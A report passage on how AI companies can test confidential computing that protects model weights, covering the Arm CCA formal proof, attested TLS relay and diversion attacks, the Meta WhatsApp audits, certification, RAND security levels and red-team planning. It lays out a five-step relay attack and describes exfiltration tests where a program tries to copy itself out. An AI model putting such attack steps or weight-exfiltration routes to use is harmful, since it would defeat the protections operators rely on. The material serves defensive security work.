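Vendors can use new tools too, and they have source code and design documents that most attackers lack. A vendor that searches first and repairs what it finds can restore some of the lost confidence. But AMD needed more than three months to send out its first fixes for StackWarp and Fabricked, and an attacker who finds a flaw with the same tool can use it immediately. A buyer should therefore ask when the vendor last tested the current version, which tools and AI models the testers used, and whether anyone has repeated the search with newer ones.

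## Formal verification and certification as further evidence

Formal verification is the mathematical proof that a design or program meets its specification. It can cover every possible input, so it avoids the sampling problem that Dijkstra pointed out. A valid proof also remains valid even if a better search tool makes an old test result worthless. Software called a proof assistant checks each step, which leaves little room for errors in the reasoning. The conclusion still depends on the quality of the specification and the assumptions about the hardware.

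### What the Arm proof covers

Arm designs processors that other companies build, and the Confidential Compute Architecture is its counterpart to TDX and SEV-SNP. In *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) present what they call the first proof of a confidential computing architecture's security guarantees.

Arm kept the new hardware simple and left the rest to firmware. The processor checks a table that records who may use each 4-kilobyte page of memory, and blocks any access the table doesn't allow. The Realm Management Monitor (RMM), a firmware program, handles the hypervisor's requests to create confidential virtual machines and give them memory. A smaller program, the EL3 Monitor, runs at the processor's highest privilege level, and only it can change the table. A mistake in either program could expose every confidential virtual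 machine on the computer, so Li and colleagues set out to verify both.

Their proof has two stages. They first showed that the code meets a detailed specification, working up through 43 layers that each hide some complexity from the next. For example, several processor cores may change the same page table at once. They proved in the lower layers that the locks make each change behave like a single step, so the higher layers can ignore the locks.

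In the second stage, they compared that specification with an ideal machine, in which each confidential virtual machine has its own memory and registers that nothing else can reach. They proved that a virtual machine always reads the same data on the real system as on the ideal one, so nobody else can observe changes to its private data, and it never sees a change it did not make. The proof does not guarantee availability, because the hypervisor can take memory back at any time, and a virtual machine that tries to use that memory stops.

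A virtual machine also has to communicate, so the ideal machine has six rules for when data may leave its private memory and registers. One rule covers the values the virtual machine passes when it calls the hypervisor. The ideal machine's description, including these rules, is about 200 lines long. A sceptical reader can check those lines without trusting the much longer specification of the firmware.

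The two programs contain about 4,300 lines of C and assembly code, counting only the parts of the EL3 Monitor that matter at runtime. Li and colleagues verified all of it except about 600 lines of start-up code. They also left out the cryptographic library that the RMM uses for attestation. The proof took 20,600 lines, or between five and six for each line of verified code. At that rate, the roughly 27,000 lines of working code that Intel added to the TDX Module for version 1.5 would need about 150,000 lines of proof. This estimate is crude, but it shows why verification suits small firmware best.

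### Bugs found by trying to prove there were none

Attempting the proof also served as a very thorough review of the code, because a proof cannot be completed where the code is wrong. Li and colleagues found several bugs in the prototype, and Arm's developers confirmed them. Three would have been hard to catch by testing.

One was a leak through the processor's registers. An assembly function set a register to zero and called a C function, which called a second assembly function to write that register to memory. The programmer expected it to write a zero. Each function looked correct when read alone, but the compiler could use the same register for a secret value in the C function, and the second assembly function would then write the secret to memory.

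Another bug depended on timing. When the RMM destroyed a virtual processor, it cleared an entry in a list and then reduced a counter. Arm processors may carry out such writes in a different order from the program. Another core could then read a count of zero and reuse the list before the entry was cleared. A tester would find this only if the processor happened to reorder the writes at the wrong moment.

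The comparison with the ideal machine revealed the third bug. The hypervisor could prepare two pages of memory for the same address in a virtual machine, then swap one for the other. The data at that address would then change without the virtual machine having changed it, which the integrity guarantee rules out.

### What the Arm proof assumes

Li and colleagues ran the firmware on an emulator because processors with the new features did not exist when they wrote the proof. The proof assumes that the real hardware will enforce the table and order its memory accesses as modeled. RAND calls for formal verification of the hardware as well at SL5, its highest security level for model weights.

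The threat model excludes physical access, including the replay of old memory contents. It also leaves side channels and deliberately induced errors to other defences. An attack like DDRop could therefore work on a machine running fully verified firmware.

The proof also applies to an early prototype. Arm (2023) describes how it checked the RMM's specification and a prototype using proof, model checking (an automated search through a system's possible states) and tests of code running on several cores. Slides by Vafeiadi Bila (2024) report that Arm had verified the specification with HOL4, another proof assistant. But verifying a specification does not verify the code that implements it. The version that developers now maintain, documented in Trusted Firmware's *Realm Management Monitor* (2026), needs its own proof, kept up to date as the code changes.

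### Attested TLS and the wrong machine

Verified firmware does not protect secrets if their owner sends them to the wrong computer. Attested TLS combines TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic, with an attestation report, so that a client can check what software is at the other end of the connection. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led two formal analyses of attested TLS, which found two different attacks.

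The first attack diverts a client's connection to a different server. In ordinary TLS, a server presents a certificate that shows who it is. Intel's version of attested TLS and a proposed standard called TLS-a send attestation evidence instead, and *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) shows that this makes the attack possible. From the evidence, the client can tell that the server runs approved software in a genuine TEE, but not whose server it is. An attacker who has broken into any one machine that passes the check can therefore use it to receive connections meant for the others.

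In the other attack, called a relay, the client accepts a genuine report from one machine while its encrypted connection ends at another. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection while TLS is still setting it up. They used ProVerif, a tool that searches a model of a protocol for attacks. None of the seven tied the report to the keys that encrypt the client's data. If the report contains the client's nonce and the server's public key, the attack works like this:

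1. The attacker steals the private key that a genuine TEE uses for TLS.
2. A client connects to the attacker's computer and sends a nonce.
3. The attacker forwards the nonce to the genuine TEE, which returns a fresh report.
4. The attacker passes on the report and uses the stolen key to sign his own connection with the client.
5. The client finds nothing wrong and sends its data, which the attacker can read.

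If the report contains only the nonce, the attacker can skip the theft.

Press coverage in July 2026 conflated the two attacks. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* opens with the diversion attack and says that the flaw affects Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and has been assigned CVE-2026-33697. But the CVE is for the relay attack, and NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists only one product, the confidential computing system Cocos AI, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33697* describes an attacker who extracts the TLS private key, and MITRE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) rates the attack as highly complex.

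### How serious the relay attack is

The answer depends mostly on how hard the private key is to steal. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a way to prove which organisation a machine belongs to, argues that well-designed versions of attested TLS fail only if a key leaks, and that under its assumptions this requires a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues say the relay works without physical access. Software inside the virtual machine usually generates the TLS key, so a bug, a copied random-number state or careless set-up could expose it. The StackWarp attack supports their claim, because it recovered an RSA private key from a guest using only software.

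Still, an attacker who has stolen a key from a TEE has already partly broken it. The relay attack makes the stolen key more useful, because it lets him intercept connections from his own computer.

Sardar and colleagues compare the CVE's severity score of 7.5 with Fabricked's 5.9 and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are a poor basis for that claim because AMD did not count the loss of confidentiality when it scored Fabricked.

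The companies involved have mostly accepted the finding. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledges it and names Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the other affected systems. Oina and Miladinovic say in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that Cocos AI has since tied its attestation reports to the TLS session at "Level 2". On Sardar's scale, this means tying them to the keys that protect connection setup. Level 3 means tying them to the keys that encrypt the client's data, which may be impossible for any report sent during setup.

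Sardar and colleagues therefore recommend attesting just after the connection is established, and the company Privasys switched to this method in September 2026. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents another design that ties attestation to the current connection and requires no changes to existing applications.

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the flaw lies in one way of tying attestation to a connection and leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. He works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but his description fits the attack.

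For model weights, the equivalent risk is in key release. The key-management service can encrypt its reply for the TEE, as it does in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design. An attacker who only relays messages then can't read the reply, but one who has stolen the TEE's private key can decrypt it and get the key to the weights.

### The audits of Meta's Private Processing

Private Processing lets an AI model summarise WhatsApp messages inside SEV-SNP virtual machines and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, so that Meta should not be able to read the messages. Meta commissioned two security companies to examine it in early 2025.

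*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a review by the security company Trail of Bits. The reviewers spent 12 engineer-weeks on it, with two on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the application code. They had the source code and access to working machines, and they ran the virtual machines under hypervisors they had modified. They did not attempt physical attacks or review AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware and drivers. They reported 28 issues, including eight high-severity ones.

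Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains some of the worst:

- The virtual machine loaded a file of settings after the processor had measured its software. An insider could add a setting that made it run malicious code, and the attestation report would still look correct.
- The measurement also left out the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. A hostile hypervisor could use them to invent a device with access to protected memory.
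- The WhatsApp client believed the firmware version stated in the attestation report. Compromised firmware can lie there, but it cannot alter the version in the certificate that AMD signs.
- Reports contained nothing from the client, so an attacker who broke into one TEE and copied its report and key could impersonate it from then on.

Trail of Bits believes that Meta could have caught many of the issues with negative testing, which means checking what happens when a component misbehaves or receives malicious input.

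Meta fully resolved 16 issues, partly resolved four, and explained why it left eight minor ones as they were. Trail of Bits later wrote that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but Meta had only partly resolved two of the high-severity issues. In one of them, the client accepted any genuine AMD processor, including one whose signing key had leaked. Hess and colleagues note that such keys were freely available online.

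The other audit took 115 person-days and involved NCC Group's cryptography, hardware and AI teams, according to the company's *Public Report* (2025). heise online's *Writing Help* reports 21 findings in total. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* says that NCC Group affirmed the service's strong privacy but warned about the other components it depends on. Both audits took place in the first half of 2025, so the number of flaws found by both would be more informative than it was for the two reviews of TDX 1.5, though the teams' scopes differed.

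The audits and the formal analysis found different kinds of flaw. A model of TLS messages does not include settings files or hardware tables, so ProVerif could not have found the first two problems in the list above. The auditors did notice that reports could be reused, and Meta followed their advice by adding the client's nonce to each report. The nonce stops an attacker from replaying an old report, but it does not stop a relay attack, because a relay can get a fresh report on demand.

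The August edition of Sardar's document, *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), listed Meta's system under the client's nonce. The September edition lists an updated specification, with a nonce and the server's public key, and still calls the system vulnerable. Anyone can publish such a draft, and it has no official standing as an internet standard, but reviewers accepted the research behind it for ESORICS, an academic security conference. Trail of Bits now recommends that attestation reports include a value derived from the whole exchange that sets up the connection.

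### What certification adds

The vendor and the auditor agree privately on an audit's scope. Under a certification scheme, an accredited laboratory follows a published method, and a public body checks its work.

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products. The vendor writes a "security target", which describes the product, the threats it resists and any assumptions about its surroundings. A laboratory then checks the product against this document. Its work includes a vulnerability analysis, which has five levels. At the lowest, the evaluators search public sources for known flaws and check whether they apply to the product. At higher levels, they study the design, look for new flaws themselves and try to exploit them.

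Evaluators score each attack by adding up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires. An attack that scores 25 or more is beyond even an attacker with "high" potential, so a product can pass the top level while still containing the flaw that the attack exploits.

DDRop shows how quickly a score can fall. The points below are illustrative, and a real evaluator might choose others.

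| Factor | Inventing the attack | Repeating it from the published designs |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than six months: 19 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Experts in several fields: 8 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Custom-made: 7 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 38 | 12 |

An attack score of 38 would not prevent certification at any level, but with a score of 12 the product could claim to resist only attackers with "basic" potential, the weakest category. The product is the same in both columns, so a certificate issued before the publication would now be misleading.

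FIPS 140-3 is narrower. It is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and performs encryption. It has four levels:

- **Level 1** requires approved algorithms but little physical protection.
- **Level 2** adds seals or coatings that show if someone has tampered with the module.
- **Level 3** requires stronger protection against opening the module, such as erasing its keys, and checks the identity of each operator.
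- **Level 4** protects the module from every side, and also against abnormal temperatures and voltages.

A module can meet all of these requirements and still be part of a system that leaks data. In Fabricked and the TDX debug flaw, for instance, the encryption algorithms worked correctly, but the attacker bypassed them.

For the same reason, a buyer has to check which product a certificate covers. Amazon's key-management service stores its keys in modules validated at Level 3 of FIPS 140-3. This validation is useful evidence about the place where an owner might keep the key to a model's weights, but it doesn't cover the confidential virtual machine that receives the key. Certification bodies publish their certificates online, so an owner considering TDX, SEV-SNP or NVIDIA's confidential GPUs should ask the vendor for a certificate number and check which parts and versions the certificate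 covers.

### How each kind of evidence fails

A valid proof can miss an attack if the specification omits the property that the attack violates. Sardar's first analysis of attested TLS did not find the relay attack. Its specification did not require the report to belong to the same connection as the client's encryption keys, so a protocol could have passed and still been open to a relay. He and his colleagues checked for this property in a second analysis, using a model in which they had already fixed diversion.

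Hardware can also break a proof's assumptions. Fabricked diverted the secure processor's writes before they reached memory, so a proof about AMD's firmware would not have prevented the attack if it assumed that those writes arrived. Sardar and colleagues describe another case, in which an instruction that supplies random numbers on AMD's Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. Proofs about protocols normally assume that an attacker can't guess a secret key, but software that relied on this instruction might have generated guessable keys.

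Certificates fail mostly because their scope excludes relevant attacks. If a security target assumes that only trustworthy people can touch the server, the evaluators have no reason to score an interposer attack. A certificate also applies only to a particular version. When a vendor fixes a flaw, the new firmware may have to wait for its own evaluation, and until then the owner has to choose between certified firmware with a known flaw and repaired firmware without a certificate. For protecting model weights, the repaired firmware is nearly always the better choice.

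## Organising the testing that protects AI model weights

No proof or certificate covers a whole deployment, so a company that keeps valuable weights in a TEE has to organise its own tests. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is a useful guide to how demanding those tests should be. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and describes five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the last.

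### What RAND asks for at each level

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Testing | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The company's own staff look for flaws at least once a year | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making a moderate effort | An accredited outside company reviews and attacks the system before anyone considers it secure; a bug bounty | None specified |
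| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Continuous penetration testing, plus an elite, well-funded outside team with the design, source code and employee credentials | Two |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | An outside team that has dealt with foreign intelligence services; repeated attempts to get data out | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A permanent team searching for unknown flaws; formal verification of key hardware | Eight |

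Each level also includes everything required at the levels below it.

RAND first asks for confidential computing at SL4, "when available", and sets three conditions. The TEE must resist physical attack. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and never leave it. The TEE must also run only signed code that someone has audited and chosen in advance, and this code must output only the model's responses. TDX and SEV-SNP do not yet meet the first condition.

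SL4 also requires a source-code audit of all the hardware that a company's devices use. RAND calls network cards and GPUs a particularly large gap. An AI company cannot close that gap alone, since only NVIDIA can give auditors access to its GPUs' firmware.

The attempts to get data out are easier to arrange. A program inside the protected area repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact an address on the internet, and human testers start from the server that holds the weights and look for a way out. These tests assume that the TEE has already failed, so they are useful however the attacker got in, even through a flaw that no reviewer has found.

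RAND's main barrier at this stage is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. It suggests a cap of perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year, though it says the figure needs more research. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second, so a full copy would take 20 years. But RAND warns that an attacker may not need a full copy. A model often works acceptably with its weights rounded to 4 bits each, and part of a model may be dangerous by itself. If 100 gigabytes were enough, an attacker could steal them in two years under the same cap. Testers should therefore measure the real output rate and challenge the company's assumption about how much an attacker needs.

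The cap limits how much text a company can sell from each copy of the model. If each token of text takes about 17 bits, 1.6 kilobytes per second allows roughly 750 tokens per second, shared among everyone using that copy. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits were practical.

At SL5, RAND proposes keeping weights in a special tamper-proof device whose enclosure meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6". But the highest level in FIPS 140-3 is Level 4, so a company that copied RAND's wording into a contract would be requiring a certification that doesn't exist. RAND adds that the standard may not be enough and that companies should consult national security agencies.

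RAND did not intend the levels as a formal standard, and the experts disagreed most about the top ones. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The exact numbers of layers are based on judgement rather than measurement.

### The draft standard for SL5

In March 2026, a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force published a first draft of a standard for SL5, the top security level. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on work that takes years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips. The group wants AI companies to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its other tasks include a roadmap, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

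The draft places some of the testing before the company buys its chips. Protections such as memory isolation have to be in the design before it goes to the factory, so the company must tell the chip maker what it needs while the architecture can still be changed. The purchase contract must also allow the company to assess the chips before accepting them. The company then tests a sample to check that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

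Testing a sample of chips is a good way to check the design, because every chip shares it, but a poor way to find chips that someone has tampered with. If an attacker has altered 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. The draft therefore separately requires inspection of critical hardware before use and periodically afterwards, for example with X-rays and electrical tests.

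Thiergart and colleagues also describe an attack that testers would miss if they tested each part separately. Each program that runs on the accelerator may be signed and harmless on its own, but an attacker may be able to leak data by running several of them in an unexpected order. They say current products have no mechanism to prevent this. Testers should therefore try combinations of approved programs, which is easier if the company approves very few.

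The draft requires tests of whether data can leave but does not say how often to run them. It describes a network with no connection to the outside world, intended mainly for a company whose models do AI research internally, which is rather different from the services that AI companies sell today. A company that serves the same model to the public would need a further design, and RAND says more research is needed on how to do this at SL5.

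### Imitating a state on a small budget

Thiergart and colleagues describe an SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. Over three years, such an attacker would put in 3,000 person-years of work, 600 times the five person-years that ten testers provide in six months.

Sella Nevo, the first-named author of RAND's report, suggests a way to narrow this gap in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The company gives its testers some of the things that a state would eventually obtain by itself:

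- **Credentials.** The testers start with logins that a capable attacker could steal or buy.
- **Design documents.** They don't have to spend months working out how the defences operate.
- **Assumed flaws.** They get, say, three cards, and can play one to get past any system that stops them, as if they had found an unknown flaw in it.

If the testers reach the weights this way, the company must count the result as a real failure, even if an ordinary attacker would not have had the cards. The company gave the testers the cards to simulate an attacker who would have them.

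Nevo's arithmetic about insiders makes it plausible that a state could get credentials. If 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98% confident in each of them, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is only about 36%, assuming their decisions are independent.

The cards suit confidential computing well, because a conventional test might spend its whole budget failing to break the TEE, without showing what happens after a break. A tester could play a card to assume that the hypervisor can read the memory of an SEV-SNP guest, which Fabricked made possible. The company would then learn whether the weights leave through the network and whether anyone notices.

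The number of cards should depend on how many layers the company claims to have. RAND defines a layer as independent if the company believes it would hold even after an attacker had completely defeated all the others, so a system with four layers should survive three cards.

But a team that can assume anything will always win, and the company will learn nothing. The two sides should agree in advance on what a card can do, based on flaws researchers have found in similar products. They should also record each card the testers play, because a break-in that needed no cards is much more urgent to fix than one that needed three.

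Nevo also wants testers' pay to depend partly on success, which should include staying hidden. He has heard companies say that their testers always get in but that the defenders always detect them. If the testers weren't rewarded for avoiding detection, this is weak evidence that the defenders would catch a real intruder.

For the same reason, the company shouldn't tell its security team what the testers are doing. A few senior people need to know, so they can stop an exercise that endangers a live service. This secrecy makes a red-team exercise hard to combine with the kind of white-box review that Google did of TDX, where the reviewers regularly asked Intel's engineers for help. A company needs both, and it should probably do the review first so the red team doesn't spend its time on simple mistakes.

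Finally, Nevo says a company needs outside testers if it wants the government or the public to rely on the result. An internal team can find just as many flaws, but people outside the company have little reason to trust its own statement that it is secure.

### A test plan for confidential inference

*Confidential Inference Systems* divides a deployment into three components: the service that runs the model, the procedure that encrypts the model and controls the key, and the environment in which engineers build the TEE's software. It lists the risks that the company inherits from its platform separately from those that the company introduces. Testers can turn this list fairly directly into a set of tests.

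| Component | Tests of what the platform supplies | Tests of what the company built |
|---|---|---|
| Inference service | Read the TEE's memory from the hypervisor; read GPU memory from the host; forge an attestation report | Start the TEE in debug mode and request the key; send malformed data to every program inside; look for unnecessary open ports |
| Model encryption and key control | Attack the key-management service and the hardware that stores its keys | Request the key from outside the TEE and from a retired image; use a stolen account to edit the policy; search for unencrypted copies |
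| Build environment | Check compilers and ready-made software for tampering | Try to slip a harmless change into the image; build the image twice and compare the results |

Some of the tests in the right-hand column need few resources. The host carries all of the TEE's network traffic, so a hostile host can pretend to be the server that looks up internet addresses or the one that holds the key. Testers can run the company's real image on a machine they control, put fake weights in it, and send it bad replies while posing as each of these servers. They should also try to open connections that the service doesn't need, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the list of permitted destinations may be too broad or out of date.

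What needs testing depends on where the company keeps its key. A cloud provider's key-management service is convenient, but the provider could bypass the service's policy. Running the service on the company's own machine avoids that problem, but the company must then write the code that checks attestation reports, and may make mistakes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 effectively require the key service to run inside a TEE as well.

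That arrangement creates another risk. Some virtual-machine TEEs have no secure permanent storage, so the key service may have to keep its keys in encrypted memory and run continuously. A power cut could erase the keys, and the weights they protect would be lost unless there is another copy. If engineers have built a way to recover the keys, an attacker can try to exploit it. Testers should switch the machine off and attack the procedure the company uses to restore the service.

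The size of the weights can also lead to encryption mistakes. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, can safely encrypt only about 64 gigabytes in one message, so a 1-terabyte model must be split into at least 15 pieces, each with a different starting value. If two pieces encrypted with the same key share a starting value, an attacker can learn how their contents differ. A tester can check for repeated starting values by inspecting the encrypted files, without seeing the weights.

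The best defence for the build environment is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same image. Two teams can then build the image on separate machines, and if the results differ, one of the machines has a fault or has been tampered with. This works only if both machines get their tools from trustworthy sources. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration that build tools for SGX came over an unencrypted connection, which would have let an attacker on the network replace them. Two machines using the replaced tools would have produced matching malicious builds.

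This plan fits RAND's requirements closely, but the agreement is not independent support for either document, because Pattern Labs (now Irregular) also supplied a co-author of RAND's report.

### Who pays, who gets access and what they publish

A flaw in TDX affects every company that uses it, so it would be wasteful for each to commission the same deep review. But a company that pays for one also helps its competitors, so each may prefer to wait for someone else to do it. By contrast, nobody else will look for mistakes in a company's own key policy or image.

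There are several ways to organise the shared part.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who gets access | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint review with a chip maker | Each company pays its own staff | A few specialists, with source code | A report after the repairs, often with omissions |
| Early samples for buyers | Usually the buyer | The buyer's testers | Often nothing |
| Bug bounty | The vendor, for each flaw it accepts | Anyone, usually without private source code | Usually an advisory after the repair |
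| Government laboratory | Taxpayers, or the vendor through fees | Approved staff | Perhaps a certificate, but seldom the flaws |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute programme | Apple | Anyone with a suitable Mac | Software images, a security guide and some source code |

Joint reviews, such as Google's two reviews of TDX, have produced the most detailed public evidence. These reviews need a chip maker willing to cooperate and a partner large enough to spare specialists for months. Most AI companies would struggle to get the same access alone, but several that buy from the same chip maker could ask together.

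Early samples let a buyer find problems while it can still refuse the chips. An AI company that spends billions on accelerators has strong bargaining power, but loses much of it once it signs the order. The contract should also let the buyer share its findings with other customers, or each may have to discover the same flaw separately.

Bounties attract more people and more kinds of expertise, but a chip maker may not pay for reports of attacks outside its threat model. An AI company could offer its own bounty for those attacks, since attackers can still use them to steal the weights.

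Government laboratories know how states attack, and RAND expects that reaching SL5 will require help from the national security community. But an intelligence agency may want to keep a flaw secret for use in its own operations. Before an AI company gives an agency access to its systems, the two should agree that the agency will report every flaw it finds to someone who can fix it.

Apple has gone furthest in letting outsiders examine a confidential AI service. Private Cloud Compute processes AI requests that are too demanding for a user's phone or computer, and Apple designed it so that Apple itself cannot read them. In October 2024, Apple released a tool that runs the service's software in a virtual machine on a Mac, along with the source code of some components. It offered up to $1 million for an attack that runs arbitrary code on the service remotely. Apple also records the service's software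 in a public log, and its devices send requests only to servers whose software is in the log. Researchers can therefore check that they are studying a version customers use.

However, researchers can't find flaws in the server's circuits or memory bus by testing a virtual machine, and Apple chooses which source code to release. The programme is meant to protect users' data, but a company could use the same approach for weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the image in the TEE contain no secrets and work with many models. A company that followed this advice could publish the image, give researchers a worthless model to steal, and pay anyone who succeeded.

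Any testing arrangement leaves someone with a list of unfixed flaws. Nevo notes that capable attackers break into the channels through which researchers report flaws. He adds that China requires researchers and companies with any presence there to report flaws to the government, which passes them to its hacking units. Fixes can take months to arrive, so an early copy of a report can be very valuable. Companies should protect these reports almost as carefully as the weights, and check which laws their testers have to obey.

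### Layers that fail together

RAND asks for several layers of defence because it expects states to know of flaws that nobody else does. Suppose a system has four layers and an attacker has a 0.2 chance of breaking each. If the layers are independent, the chance of breaking all four is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or one in 625.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that one shared flaw defeats every layer at once. The attacker's chance of success becomes:

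0.05 + (0.95 × 0.0016) ≈ 0.0515

The risk is now about 32 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the shared flaw. Doubling the number of layers to eight would reduce the risk only from 5.15% to 5.00%, while halving the chance of a shared flaw would reduce it to about 2.7%. These numbers are illustrative, but a company that already has several good layers should usually spend any additional money on looking for what those layers have in common.

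The layers of defence in a confidential computing system often share a point of failure. For example, a forged attestation report can get an attacker past memory isolation, key release and encryption of the stored weights. If the same administrator can edit the key policy, approve new images and silence the alarms, a single stolen account may defeat three more layers.

A hardware limit on outgoing data complements a TEE better because it works even if the processor, the firmware and attestation all fail. The limit and the TEE can still share a weakness, for instance if the same technician has access to both.

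In one part of their design, Thiergart and colleagues deal with shared flaws by requiring two network encryptors in a row, from different manufacturers. The two devices might still contain the same open-source library or chip, so the company should ask both suppliers for a list of components before counting the devices as separate layers.

Under RAND's rule, testers examine each layer separately, and the whole system fails if any layer fails. With four independent layers that each have a 0.2 chance of being breakable, and testers who never miss a flaw, 59% of systems would fail the test. With eight layers, 83% would. The rule is strict given the small chance of a complete break-in, but that chance is small only if every layer is as strong as the company believes. The rule also makes the company repair a broken layer while the others still protect the weights.

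Testing the layers one at a time won't reveal the dependencies they share. The company also needs someone to trace every key, account, supplier and piece of firmware that each layer relies on, and a red team free to attack the whole system by any route.

### What AI companies say they do

AI companies have publicly described some of their defences. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it listed more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at non-state attackers. They included limits on outgoing bandwidth and a requirement that two people approve certain actions. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it had engaged the security company SpecterOps to attack its systems continuously, and it raised its highest bug bounty to $100,000. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels to recommend how securely the company should protect models with particular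 dangerous capabilities.

None of these announcements reported results from testing a TEE that held weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic didn't report any either. They offered design principles and said that their discussion of threats was not a full security review. Outsiders can therefore see what the companies intend to do, but have little basis for judging how well their defences work.

Current security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI and former security chiefs from Google DeepMind and Google Cloud contributed to the SL5 draft. The draft notes that they do not necessarily endorse all of it, and it does not commit their companies to meeting it.

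### Deciding on release, and when to test again

Someone has to decide whether the tests are good enough for real weights to go into the system. At SL4, RAND gives the security team a veto over product decisions that could weaken security, even when those decisions matter commercially. Thiergart and colleagues let the company's chief security officer or a site's security manager approve the buildings. All of these people work for a company that may lose money if a launch is late. It would be sensible for outside testers to report the facts, the security chief to decide, and the board to hear about any disagreement between the testers and the chief.

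RAND and the SL5 Task Force give many requirements but no single pass mark for a TEE. "The testers found nothing" would be a bad one, because a weak team can meet it more easily than a strong one. The following conditions would be harder to satisfy by accident:

- No known, unrepaired flaw would let an attacker in the threat model read the weights or get the key.
- Every layer has held while the testers treated the others as broken.
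- Testers starting beside the weights have failed to get a useful amount of data out, and the defenders have noticed them trying.
- For everything the testers excluded, the company has named another safeguard and someone has tested it.

The last condition matters most for physical attacks. If the company relies on physical security because the chip maker doesn't claim to protect against attacks on the memory bus, it should pay someone to try to get into the building with an interposer. If it rents machines and the operator won't allow such a test, it has not met the condition and should keep its most valuable weights elsewhere.

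A test result also needs an expiry date. New firmware, a new generation of chips, a change to the image or the key policy, the publication of a relevant attack, and a much better AI tool for finding flaws should each lead to a new test. If the model whose weights are being protected is replaced by a more capable one, that may justify a new test even if nothing else has changed, because more attackers will want to steal it.

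The company can't retest thoroughly before every update. RAND wants production systems to have critical security updates within seven days from SL3 upwards, while Google's second review of TDX took five months. Waiting for a full review would leave a known flaw open for too long. The company should instead keep an automated set of tests, including every attack that has worked before, and run it on each new version within hours. It can then install the update and give the testers time to look for new flaws. The automated tests would also show if a new generation of chips lacks an earlier fix, as may have happened with Fabricked.

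Busy companies are likely to postpone the longer tests, but they can use the key policy to make that difficult. Approval for each image and firmware version could expire after, say, six months. Unless someone had retested the system and renewed the approval by then, the key-management service would not release the key the next time a machine requested it.
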